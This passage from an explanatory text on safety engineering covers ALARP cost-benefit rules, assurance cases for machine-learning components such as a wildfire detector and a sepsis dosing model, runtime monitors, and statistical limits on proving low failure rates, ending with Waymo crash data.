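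The shuttle is near the bottom of the tolerable band. Suppose its route affects 5,000 people whose average risk of death is 0.4 in a million a year, or 0.002 expected deaths a year in total. If the sensor halved that figure for ten years, it would prevent 0.01 deaths, a benefit worth £24,670. At £60,000, the sensor would cost 2.4 times that benefit. The town could refuse the sensor if the factor were 2, but would have to fit it if the factor were 3.

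The calculation so far leaves out injuries. If the sensor would also prevent 0.05 permanently incapacitating injuries over the ten years, preventing them adds £10,360 to the benefit, even at the 2003 value. The total benefit is then £35,030 and the ratio of cost to benefit is 1.7, so the town must fit the sensor even with a factor of 2.

### Rules that limit what the calculation can justify

The operator doing a cost-benefit analysis usually wants to avoid the measure, so HSE limits what the analysis can be used to justify. First, relevant good practice comes before any calculation. An operator cannot use cost-benefit analysis to reject an established measure unless the alternative is unequivocally at least as effective. But HSE warns that even a universal industry practice may not be good enough.

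ORR found that most rail safety measures need no cost-benefit analysis, because a law, a standard or familiar practice already indicates what to do. A new technology may have no such practice to follow. The analysis then matters more, but the figures used in it are also at their least reliable.

Cost-benefit analysis also cannot justify an intolerable risk, even if every remaining measure would cost a hundred times its benefit. HSE does not accept it as a justification for evidently poor engineering or for breaking a specific legal duty. Even where the analysis is legitimate, an ALARP argument cannot rest on it alone.

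The operator's ability to pay doesn't affect whether a safety measure costs too much. A bus company close to bankruptcy must fit the same sensor as a wealthy one. Otherwise, the poorest operators could run the most dangerous vehicles, and a company could lower its obligations by keeping its safety subsidiary short of money. The rule may seem harsh if the alternative is no bus service.

Operators can also inflate the cost of a measure. HSE does not let them count the cost of a luxury version, or of a shutdown that they could have combined with planned maintenance. If an oil company pauses production to fit a valve and will pump the same oil later, it can count only the cost of the delay, not the value of the oil.

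When several options pass the test, the operator must choose the one that leaves the lowest risk. HSE compares each option with the present situation, which can produce odd results. Suppose the shuttle has no sensor of this kind, and the town can buy a simpler one that costs £30,000 and brings benefits of £30,000, or a better one that costs £60,000 and brings benefits of £35,030. Both pass with a factor of 2, so the town must buy the better sensor, even though the extra £30,000 brings only £5,030 of extra benefit, a ratio of about 6. If the town had fitted the simpler sensor last year, it could now refuse to upgrade, because that ratio is above 2. The rule does at least prevent an operator from using a cheaper, less effective option to avoid a better one when it is choosing between them.

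#### Uncertain inputs

HSE expects a sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with other plausible inputs. If the better sensor costs £200,000, the ratio is 5.7, well above a factor of 2. But if the accident rate were three times the estimate, the benefit would be £105,090 and the ratio 1.9, so the town would have to fit the sensor. HSE therefore does not find a refusal compelling if the ratio exceeds the factor by less than the uncertainty in the inputs.

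This rule is demanding because HSE puts the uncertainty about how often a major accident will happen at a factor of ten or more. ORR reports that after a collision at Salisbury, the train operator LNER looked at ways to improve the equipment on its 65 Azuma trains that drops sand on the rails for grip. Two options were grossly disproportionate. A third was only potentially so, and LNER said it would do further sensitivity analysis before deciding.

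#### Risk moved onto other people

A safety measure can protect one group but endanger another. If a factory's fans blow toxic fumes out of a workshop and into the street, HSE subtracts the added risk to passers-by from the benefit to the workers, because the hazard is the same. If the measure creates a new hazard, HSE treats it separately. For example, scaffolders who put up a screen to protect pedestrians from falling tools might fall. The builder must put up the screen and make the scaffolders' work as safe as is reasonably practicable, unless the risk to the scaffolders would still be greater than the risk the screen removes.

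If the sensor made the shuttle brake hard more often, the town would likewise have to protect standing passengers, perhaps by adding seats, and could not treat the sensor as purely a safety improvement.

#### Refusal in practice

An organisation that rejects one safety measure should still look for others. ORR gives the example of Nexus, which runs the Tyne and Wear Metro. Nexus concluded that rebuilding its escalators would be grossly disproportionate because most accidents on them were minor, so it paid instead for a campaign aimed at passengers with luggage, vulnerable people and people who had been drinking.

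Godfrey and Hines (2026), in *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail*, describe the first uses of a cost-benefit tool at Network Rail, the company that runs most of Britain's track. After the Salisbury collision, Network Rail refused to alter existing train protection equipment, partly because the change would not have addressed the poor grip that investigators had identified. After two other accidents, it accepted better management of trackside vegetation because the safety benefit outweighed the cost. That is a sufficient reason to accept a measure, but the law can also require measures whose cost exceeds their safety benefit. Network Rail would fail in this duty if it rejected every measure whose benefit did not outweigh its cost.

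### Reverse ALARP

Safety engineers call it "reverse ALARP" when an operator applies the test to a safeguard already in place. The operator compares what it would save by removing the safeguard with the safety that would be lost, and concludes that it can remove the safeguard because the saving is grossly larger.

Suppose the town fits the £60,000 sensor, and two years later the supplier raises its maintenance price to £20,000 a year. The sensor's benefit is still about £3,500 a year, so the ratio of cost to benefit is about 5.7. The town could point out that a neighbour with the same shuttles would not have to buy a sensor at that price, and that the money might prevent more injuries if spent on street lighting. It is hard to see why it should matter so much that the town fitted the sensor before the price rose.

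When the town calculates the saving from removing a safeguard, it may count only future costs, because the purchase price is already spent. Operators who include that price will overstate the saving. An effective safeguard also looks unnecessary, because few accidents happen while it is working. Finally, the risk of removing one safeguard depends on which others remain. If two sensors each detect nearly every pedestrian, removing either one adds little risk while the other is in place. Two separate calculations could therefore justify removing both, which would leave the warden with no protection.

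HSE lets operators relax controls when circumstances change, provided the risk remains as low as reasonably practicable. Its guidance for major hazard sites says this will be exceptional, for example when new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, or when far fewer people are at risk. If the school closed and few pedestrians still used the crossing, the town would have a similar case for removing the sensor. A higher maintenance bill is a much weaker reason, since the danger to the warden hasn't changed, and the town would do better to look for another supplier.

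### Pricing lives and false precision

Many people find it offensive to put a price on a life. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) restricts monetary values for life to policies for whole groups and rules them out for compensation or decisions about a known individual. A mine owner can use them when deciding which of many roadways to support, without knowing where the rock will fall, but nobody should use them once a miner is trapped behind a rock fall.

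Any limit on safety spending also implies a value for preventing a death, even if nobody states it. Without a stated figure, a company might reject one measure that costs £1 million per death prevented and adopt another that costs £50 million, and nobody would notice that the same money could have saved more people.

This reply answers the charge that the method is callous, but it doesn't show that willingness to pay is the right basis for the figure. What I would pay to reduce my own risk may be much less than what I would demand before letting somebody else increase it, and the crossing warden is in the second position. A disproportion factor above 1 partly corrects this, though nobody derived the factors for that purpose. The Treasury treats unequal and involuntary exposure as separate reasons for government to act, and wants quantitative methods to aid judgement without replacing it.

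The figure of £9,283 is also too precise. If the frequency of the explosion is uncertain by a factor of ten in each direction, the benefit could be from £930 to £93,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, the most the plant should spend is then between £9,300 and £930,000.

HSE presents the calculation as a coarse screening method, and the range is narrow enough for that purpose. A £5,000 alarm is justified and a £5 million rebuild is not, wherever the true value lies. The calculation cannot settle whether a £200,000 measure is justified. The burden of proof is on the operator, who therefore has to take the measure unless they can show gross disproportion. HSE similarly advises operators of major hazard sites to adopt measures that seem reasonable at first sight when uncertainty is large.

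### Systems with connected risks

The calculations above assess one measure at a time. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, in *Interpreting ALARP*, studied safety arguments from several industries and found that developers commonly claim the whole system's risk is ALARP because the risk from each hazard is. The developers typically gave no justification for this inference, which can fail in several ways.

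The test can fail because of how costs are counted. Menon and colleagues mention software analysis tools, which may be worth buying only if several systems share them. Suppose a tool costs £90,000 and would bring £20,000 of safety benefit to each of three systems, and a safety measure can be refused only if it costs more than twice its benefit. Each team can refuse the tool, because it costs 4.5 times the benefit to that team's system. But the company must buy it, because it costs only 1.5 times the £60,000 benefit to all three systems.

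Measures can also work against each other or depend on the same resource. On a submarine, a measure against fire may increase the risk of drowning. A remote operator who can take control of a shuttle may be a good safeguard against each of three hazards, but not if all three occur at once on different streets. Assuming that the operator's full attention is available for each hazard counts the same attention three times.

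Menon and colleagues recommend that developers justify how they divide the system's risk, and check for omissions, double counting and interactions. This helps only if someone can see the whole system. In their military example, different people are responsible for training and for operations. More realistic training is more dangerous but makes operations safer, so the best overall result may require a training risk that would not be ALARP in isolation. Neither side can make that trade-off if each has to minimise its own risk and knows nothing of the other's.

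It is also unclear how far the law permits such trades. ORR says that operators may not offset one risk against another and must control each as far as reasonably practicable. Menon and colleagues cite nuclear guidance that accepts an increase in one risk if it brings a measurably greater decrease in others. The two positions are compatible if the operator first takes every reasonable measure that reduces one risk without increasing another, but they conflict when the only way to reduce one risk is to increase another.

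Menon and colleagues find no consensus on whether the test should use the expected risk or the worst plausible one when the risk itself is uncertain. If the town's best estimate is 0.002 deaths a year but it cannot rule out 0.02, the £200,000 sensor fails the test on the first figure and passes on the second. Some safety work, such as extra testing, changes the estimate without changing the system. In this case, a £10,000 trial that narrowed the range might be the most useful thing for the town to buy.

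## Why evidence about a learned component supports a weaker claim

A trial improves a risk estimate only if its results carry over to the system in use. Engineers have reason to expect this of conventional software because they break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code for it, colleagues read the code, and testers measure how much of it their tests have run. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, explain that machine learning removes all three reasons. Nobody breaks "recognise a wildfire" down into instructions, people cannot follow a trained network as they would follow code, and the usual measures of test coverage are meaningless for it.

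The main evidence left is how often the component gave the right answer on a set of examples. Engineers who have tested a pedestrian detector this way can argue only that it finds a certain share of pedestrians in conditions like those of the test, whereas checking a shuttle's braking code lets them argue that it applies the brakes whenever a sensor reports an obstacle within ten metres.

### The specification gap

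The problem starts before anyone collects data, when people specify what the system should do. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes a gap between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify, and gives three causes: the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system and its interactions with people, and the transfer of decisions to a machine that lacks a person's understanding of the situation. For example, a driver knows without being told that someone carrying a mattress across the road is a pedestrian, but an engineer who writes a definition to cover that case, a child in a pushchair and a person half hidden by a van will still leave something out.

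Sometimes even experts don't know the right answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) explains that it uses a method that learns from outcomes because the medical literature does not settle what good treatment for sepsis is. Developers often choose machine learning because nobody can specify the task, so writing the specification more carefully will not make it complete.

Changing the requirement can sometimes narrow the gap between the evidence and the safety claim. Burton and Herd suggest requiring a vehicle to detect every obstacle, human or not, so that it doesn't have to identify which ones are pedestrians, though it would then also stop for cardboard boxes.

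Examiners can license human drivers after a test of less than an hour, even without a complete specification of good driving, because they can rely on long experience of how people generalise. Someone who recognises a stop sign in sunshine will recognise it in drizzle. This is much less certain for neural networks, because small changes to an image can change the answer. Habli and colleagues describe tests of several image classifiers in which the most accurate one on clear pictures was not always the most accurate on hazy ones.

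### The six stages of AMLAS

The most developed method for building a safety case around a learned component is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Researchers at the University of York set it out in Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Each of its six stages produces part of the argument:

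| Stage | Claim it must support |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in a defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The machine-learning requirements capture the intent of those safety requirements |
| 3. Data | The data are sufficient for developing and checking the model |
| 4. Learning | The development approach is suitable, and the chosen model meets its requirements on the developers' own test data |
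| 5. Verification | The model also meets them on data that played no part in its development |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the real system, throughout its life |

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the stages for a camera-based detector of stop signs. The hazard is that a car misses a sign and enters a junction at speed. In the first stage, engineers might start from how many signs a careful and competent driver misses per 1,000 miles. They then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many video frames of each sign it will capture, and how much distance it needs to stop. The example requires the detector to find a sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. The detector must also falsely report a sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place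 real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

An error rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose the car passes 100 stop signs and captures 40 frames of each. A detector that scores 95% could miss two frames of every sign, and the car would still stop every time. It could also detect 95 of the signs in every frame and never detect the other five, and the car would drive through five junctions without stopping. The requirement is adequate only if misses are spread across the signs, and they may not be, for example when a branch hides a sign in every frame.

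The second stage turns the three requirements into a score that developers can compute, in this example a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, so a model could make up for missed signs by locating the others more precisely. The developers therefore have to show that a score of 0.90 guarantees all three original requirements. They must also reach that score across a range of conditions. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs, for 1,728 combinations.

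The data in the third stage must be relevant to the intended use, complete, accurately labelled and balanced between the kinds of case. Paterson and colleagues imagine developers who have German images for a car that will drive in Britain. They remove the signs that British roads don't have, and add synthetic images because too few of the real ones show heavy rain. Collecting a hundred images of each combination of conditions would require 172,800 images, even though the list of conditions does not include snow. Developers can check how well training data represent the world only against features that somebody thought to list.

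In the fourth stage, the developers train many models, choose one and record the reasons for their choice in a log. Those reasons can't explain why the model gives a particular answer. A network might recognise stop signs by their shape, or partly by the junctions behind them. Both versions could get the same test score, but only the second would fail at a temporary sign on a straight road.

Verification, the fifth stage, uses difficult cases collected by people outside the development team. In the example, they gradually add fog to the images to find the density at which the score drops below 0.90. For some networks, mathematical methods can prove that no fog below a certain density will change the network's answer. The proof covers only the images in the verification set and the mathematical model of fog. These methods can't yet handle many of the networks that industry uses.

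The sixth stage covers the move to real hardware and use. A car's computer may store the network's numbers less precisely than the developers' machines did, so the developers must repeat the tests on it. They also need to keep monitoring the system once it is in use. Paterson and colleagues report that users of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer found a hazard the designers had missed. The system could mark too little of the tissue on the map it produced while still correctly classifying the sample as cancerous, which counted as a success by the measure of correct classification.

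AMLAS shows developers what they have to justify and makes it harder to leave out a step, but it doesn't determine how much evidence is enough. Paterson and colleagues list as open questions how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify the demands on data, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid. The published applications show that teams can follow the method, but not that it prevents accidents.

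### Doubts about context, evidence and inference

To find the weak points in such an argument, Burton and Herd ask separately whether the assumptions about the task and its setting are right (context), whether the test results and other findings are trustworthy and relevant (evidence), and whether the conclusion follows from them (inference).

They express the aim as a probability. Slightly simplified, a component is acceptably safe if:

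Pr(its output meets the safety requirement, given that the input is within the assumed setting) ≥ the acceptance target

The probability that a learned component gives a correct output depends on how often each kind of input occurs in use, which nobody knows exactly for something like city traffic. A test measures the share of correct outputs in a sample. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on 1% of clear images and 10% of foggy ones. If a tenth of the test images are foggy, its measured failure rate is 1.9%. On a coast where three in ten images are foggy, the same detector has a failure rate of 3.7%.

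More test images with the same mix of weather would make the 1.9% figure more precise, but it would still be wrong for the coast. This is a doubt about context. There would be doubt about the evidence if the people labelling the images had missed pedestrians who were barely visible in the fog, because the detector would not be penalised for missing them too. The inference is doubtful if the score treats all pedestrians alike, since missing one at the kerb is more dangerous than missing one across a park.

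Burton and Herd conclude that statistical claims about machine learning always depend on assumptions that engineers can support only with qualitative reasons. They recommend using a system in simpler surroundings at first and relaxing the restrictions as experience accumulates. This seems right, although it means that the first people are exposed to the system when the evidence is weakest.

### What justifies 95% for the wildfire detector

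Hawkins and colleagues based the satellite service's 95% target on FIRMS, an existing NASA service that misses 5% of fires. Like GAMAB, this approach uses an existing system as the standard.

The comparison is partly convincing. FIRMS relies on satellites that pass over a given place every 14 hours to two days, and it takes about three hours to report what they detect, so in the worst case a warning comes about 51 hours after a fire becomes visible. The new service would use eight small satellites and aims to warn within three hours of a fire starting. If it misses the same share of fires as FIRMS and reports the rest much sooner, the region is better off.

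But a miss rate means little unless we know which fires count. The network's requirement covers only fires above a recognised intensity threshold, and the developers excluded fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres and all fires at night. Small fires are the easiest to put out, so early warning may be most useful for some of the fires that the 95% figure excludes. The comparison with FIRMS is also fair only if its 5% figure covers the same kinds of fire.

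The limit on false alerts suits its context even less well. FIRMS produces about 52 false alerts a month across the whole United States, equal to about 1% of the roughly 5,000 fires it detects there each month. Hawkins and colleagues used the same monthly figure of 52 for a service covering only Oregon. In the illustrative region with 200 fires a year, a rate of 1% would mean about two false alerts a year, but the requirement allows 624.

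Another approach is to work backwards from the harm people will accept. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) recommends breaking down safety targets for the whole system into numerical requirements for each component. Suppose the region's authorities will accept one fire a year without a prompt response, and lookouts report four in five of the fires that the network misses. The network may then miss five of the 200 fires, so it must find 97.5%. If the lookouts reported nine in ten, 95% would be enough. The required figure therefore depends on how many of the missed fires the lookouts report, and the developers would have to revise it if the region dismissed half the lookouts.

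#### What the tests showed

The developers tested the network on 1,000 small image tiles and found eight misses and no false alerts. Hawkins and colleagues report this as finding 99.2% of fires, well above the required 95%, but that figure is a share of all the tiles, not of the tiles containing fires. If only 100 of the tiles had contained a fire, the network would have missed 8% of the fires and failed the requirement. The labels came from an automatic procedure that nobody had corrected by hand, and the labelled data covered only South America in a single year.

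A separate team then chose test images from other parts of the world. The network failed on every urban image, with many false detections, although urban land was within its intended scope. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the safety case should record cities as a limitation on use. The developers' own tests had not revealed this problem, which is a good reason for independent verification.

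The last tests simulated satellite passes over Oregon. The developers had planned to compare the results with FIRMS, but its satellites had photographed the area at different times, so the developers inspected the images by eye. Some pixels were ambiguous, so the error counts depend on how they are read. The most generous reading gives no misses and no false alerts, a moderate one gives 4 misses and 27 false alerts, and the strictest gives 7 and 96. The misses stay under 1% on every reading, which is reassuring. Hawkins and colleagues say the strictest count only marginally exceeds the limit of 52 false alerts, though 96 is nearly twice the limit. The limit also covers a whole month of operation, so getting even the moderate result twice in a month would exceed it.

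The assessor must still infer harm from missed fires. A fire that the network misses on one satellite pass may be found on the next, and newer designs use these repeated passes. *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites* (Pearl, 2026) combines several kinds of sensor and updates the probability of a fire each time a satellite passes over. A 5% miss rate per pass could then be quite safe, but much less so if the misses were concentrated in the hottest week of the year, when smoke covers the region and the crews are already busy.

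### What would show that 8% is enough for the sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) studied a model that recommends doses of both. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to choose the actions that bring the highest reward. The researchers trained it on records of intensive-care patients, with a reward of 15 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty of 15 if not. Smaller rewards during treatment depended on organ function and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen.

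Doctors normally change vasopressor doses gradually, because a sudden change can cause dangerously high or low blood pressure or disturb the heart's rhythm. Jia and colleagues counted a change as large if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. They then counted the patients who had at least one such change among 2,160 whose records they had kept for testing:

| Source of the doses | Patients with a large change | Share |
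|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, as recorded | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Retrained model | 170 | 8% |

*ICU-Sepsis* (2024), which presents a simulated environment for testing such models, attributes sudden changes to choosing each dose from the patient's current state alone. Jia and colleagues therefore gave the model an additional input, the change from the previous dose. They also added a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

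loss = prediction error + existing penalty + λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The last term, weighted by λ, is zero for any change up to 0.75 and grows with the excess above that. If λ is small, training will still produce a model that recommends sudden changes where it predicts a large benefit. If λ is very large, the model may avoid sudden changes even for a patient whose blood pressure has collapsed and needs a high dose at once. Some large changes remain because the penalty discourages them without forbidding them.

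Jia and colleagues required sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice" and concluded that the retrained model met this requirement, but they had not set a numerical threshold in advance. The retrained model's rate of sudden changes is less than a quarter of the original model's but nearly three times the clinicians', and the requirement doesn't specify which comparison matters.

The threshold also misses some sharp increases in dose. The model chooses among five vasopressor levels, whose typical doses are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. Going from 0.04 to 0.786 multiplies the dose almost twentyfold, but the change of 0.746 is just under the threshold, so it is not penalised or counted as large. A model could therefore satisfy the measure by recommending a tiny dose before a huge one. To rule this out, the researchers would need to report the whole distribution of changes and how often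 each patient had one.

Showing that 8% is enough would also require clinical evidence. Specialists could review the 170 patients' cases and judge how many of the recommended changes were reasonable responses to an emergency and how many would probably have caused harm. They should do the same for the clinicians' 60, since a common practice may itself be harmful.

The risk also depends on how often doctors would follow the advice. In the workflow that Jia and colleagues designed, the doctor writes down a dose, then sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision. If doctors stopped nine in ten of the large changes, 17 of the 170 patients would still receive one. If they stopped only half, 85 would, more than in the clinicians' own records. A study with doctors and simulated patients could measure how often doctors stop these changes without putting anyone at risk.

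Finally, there would have to be evidence that patients do better with the model. The test used records of patients treated by clinicians, so nobody saw how patients would respond where the model's doses differed from the clinicians'. Jia and colleagues had not run a clinical trial and present their analysis as a step before one. The organ function score, SOFA, is a poor substitute for such evidence. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the score depends partly on the vasopressor dose itself. A model could therefore improve it by recommending less of the drug, whether or not the patient was recovering.

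Newer work deals with parts of the problem. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) adds a separate safety limit of 8.5 millimoles per litre on blood lactate, which at least concerns the patient's condition rather than the dose. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, a study of another sepsis model called the AI Clinician, derives a set of unsafe scenarios from four clinical hazards. Defining unsafe scenarios is a promising way to work around the missing specification, because doctors who disagree about the best dose may still agree that a particular dose would be dangerous.

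### Monitors, redundancy and limits on use

Engineers argue that safety depends on the whole system, not just the learned component considered so far, and that other parts can reduce how much must be shown about that component. Habli and colleagues give the example of a drone with a learned component that stabilises its flight. A monitor can block unexpectedly large commands before they reach the propellers. A bad output is then less likely to make the drone crash, so the safety case for the component can be less demanding.

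The sepsis model could have a monitor of this kind, a few lines of ordinary software that compare each recommended dose with the current one and withhold any change above a set limit until a senior doctor approves it. The monitor doesn't need to work out the right dose, and engineers can check its code by conventional methods. It would then matter much less whether the model recommends large changes for 8% of patients or 3%. But a wrong dose that stayed steady would pass the check, so engineers would still need evidence about the model for that hazard.

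A monitor for the wildfire detector is much harder to design. It could reject an alert located in the sea, but when the network misses a fire, there is no alert to check. To notice the miss, the monitor would have to detect the fire itself. Habli and colleagues point out more generally that an image classifier is hard to assess while it is running because there is no known right answer to compare its output with. Reports from the ground can later reveal misses and help correct the estimated miss rate, but they come too late to help with the fire that was missed.

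Some developers try to avoid this difficulty by detecting unfamiliar inputs instead of wrong answers. If an image looks unlike the training data, the system hands over to a person or a simpler method. Burton and Herd find all three kinds of doubt in this approach. Engineers cannot define "unfamiliar" precisely if they have never fully defined what is familiar (context). Unfamiliar inputs are rare, so it is hard to test whether the detector catches them (evidence). It is also uncertain how many of the component's errors come from unfamiliar inputs, since a network can be wrong about an ordinary image too (inference).

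#### When two detectors fail together

Redundancy means having a second way to do the same job. If two satellites each miss 5% of fires independently of one another, both will miss only 0.25%, which is one fire every two years in a region with 200 fires a year. But if thick cloud causes four in five of the misses and hides the ground from both satellites, both will miss at least 4% of fires, or eight a year. A lookout on a hill is likely to be a more useful second detector than another satellite, even if the lookout misses more fires overall. Two networks trained on the same images may likewise fail on the same inputs.

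People can also provide the redundancy. Hawkins and colleagues allow for this in the AMLAS guidance, but warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A doctor who has seen the model give good advice 200 times may not look closely at the next recommendation. The safety case can take credit for the doctor's check only to the extent that there is evidence that doctors catch the model's errors under normal working conditions.

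#### Enforcing a limit on use

A developer can also restrict where the component operates, for example by excluding cities from the wildfire detector's coverage. This limit is easy to enforce because the satellite's position is known and the software can suppress alerts from urban areas. A fog limit for a car is harder to enforce because fog obscures the camera that has to judge its density. Restrictions also leave risks that must be handled by other means. Fires at the edge of a town threaten more people than fires in remote forest, so the region would need another way to find them, and the safety case for the whole service would have to include it.

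### Standards for machine-learning components

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It calls for an assurance argument and covers safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring in use. Burton and Herd, writing while it was in development, describe it as based on ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any fault. Paterson and colleagues count it among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported. A carmaker that follows the specification will have addressed the main links between hazard and evidence, but must still justify its own targets, because the specification does not set an acceptable error rate for a stop-sign detector.

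In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine-learning applications that assist people or work in a team with them. Its central idea is "learning assurance". Engineers cannot trace a network's behaviour back to requirements line by line, so they must instead show that they have controlled the data, the training and the verification of the trained model. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and opened them for consultation.

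In aviation, too, the two kinds of evidence can be far apart. Under European rules for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure should be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. Evidence for a learned component often comes as a percentage of test images. A vision system that misreads one runway image in a thousand may be excellent by machine learning standards but still nowhere near that target on its own. Habli and colleagues describe a common design in which a monitor switches to a conventional function when the learned one performs badly. This works for a component that uses a camera to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway if another instrument can measure the aircraft's position, but without that second measurement the monitor has nothing to check the component against.

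## How much testing supports a claim of low risk

If no second instrument can catch a learned component's mistakes, the developer has to show by testing that the component rarely makes them. The number of trials needed depends mostly on how low a failure rate the developer wants to claim.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose the town's shuttle approaches the school crossing while somebody is on it. It either stops or fails to stop, and each approach is one trial. If the probability of failure is p, the probability of n trials in a row without a failure is:

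(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The highest plausible failure rate p after n tests without a failure can be taken as the rate at which such a clean run has a 5% probability. At that rate, np = −ln 0.05, which is very close to 3, so p is about 3/n. Any higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

The town therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to support a target of 1 in 100,000. That is about four years of driving if the shuttle meets somebody on the crossing 200 times a day. If one failure occurs, the 3 becomes 4.74 and the town needs about 474,000 trials.

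The town must choose its plan before it starts. Suppose it intends to stop at 300,000 trials if none fail, and to continue to 474,000 if one does. A shuttle that fails exactly 1 time in 100,000 then has two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, so the town's real confidence is about 92% rather than 95%.

#### What counts as a trial

The bound assumes that the trials are independent, that they are representative of real use, and that the system stays the same throughout. Independence is easy to overestimate. A camera may record 300 frames during one approach, but if low sun blinds it in one frame, it will probably blind it in the next. A test on 300,000 frames from 1,000 approaches is therefore closer to 1,000 independent trials, which support a bound no better than 3 in 1,000.

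Vehicles that share software can also fail together. In early April 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan at once, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

Unrepresentative trials and unfamiliar inputs also weaken the bound. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) work through a stop-sign detector for German roads. They require 99.99% confidence that it misses at most 0.2% of signs without a warning. On 100,000 test images of stop signs, the detector passes if it misses fewer than 149.

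But cars cross into France and sign designs change, so some inputs will come from outside the tested setting. Kläs and colleagues suppose that one input in 2,000 does, and assume the worst case, in which the detector fails on all of them. The allowed miss rate for German signs then falls to 0.15%, or roughly 105 misses. If more than 0.2% of inputs came from outside the setting, no test result could show that the detector meets the target.

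Finally, the bound depends on how many of the failures the checkers notice. If they catch only half, n trials with no recorded failures support an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate, rather than 3/n.

### Why testing cannot show extremely low failure rates

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this kind of reasoning to flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need 342 years.

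Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular shortcut of having separate teams each write a version of a program and then multiplying the versions' failure probabilities. Separate teams often make similar mistakes, and proving that their versions fail independently would take as much testing as proving the low failure rate directly.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if all you know about a system is that it has run for some period without failing, it has about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. Ten years without a failure would therefore give about even odds of another ten, which is far too low for an aircraft. Good design methods and skilled staff give reason to expect better, but nobody can measure their effect precisely enough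 to justify a figure like one in a billion.

The numbers are less extreme for cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they match the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, twelve and a half years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

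### What driverless mileage shows so far

The robotaxi company Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. They drove in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the crashes it must report to the American road safety regulator with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same counties. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and it leaves out freeways. About 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them.

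The table gives the crash counts behind Waymo's published percentages. The ranges come from a standard calculation for rare events, which treats the human rate as exact and so understates the uncertainty.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
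| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Head-on crash with airbag deployment | 13 | 9 | 31% | 68% fewer to 31% more |

There is now enough data for the first five rows, but not for head-on crashes. Results for single cities can also mislead. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but its cars have driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes on average over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none. By the 3/n rule, Waymo's rate in Atlanta could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, compared with a human rate of 0.22.

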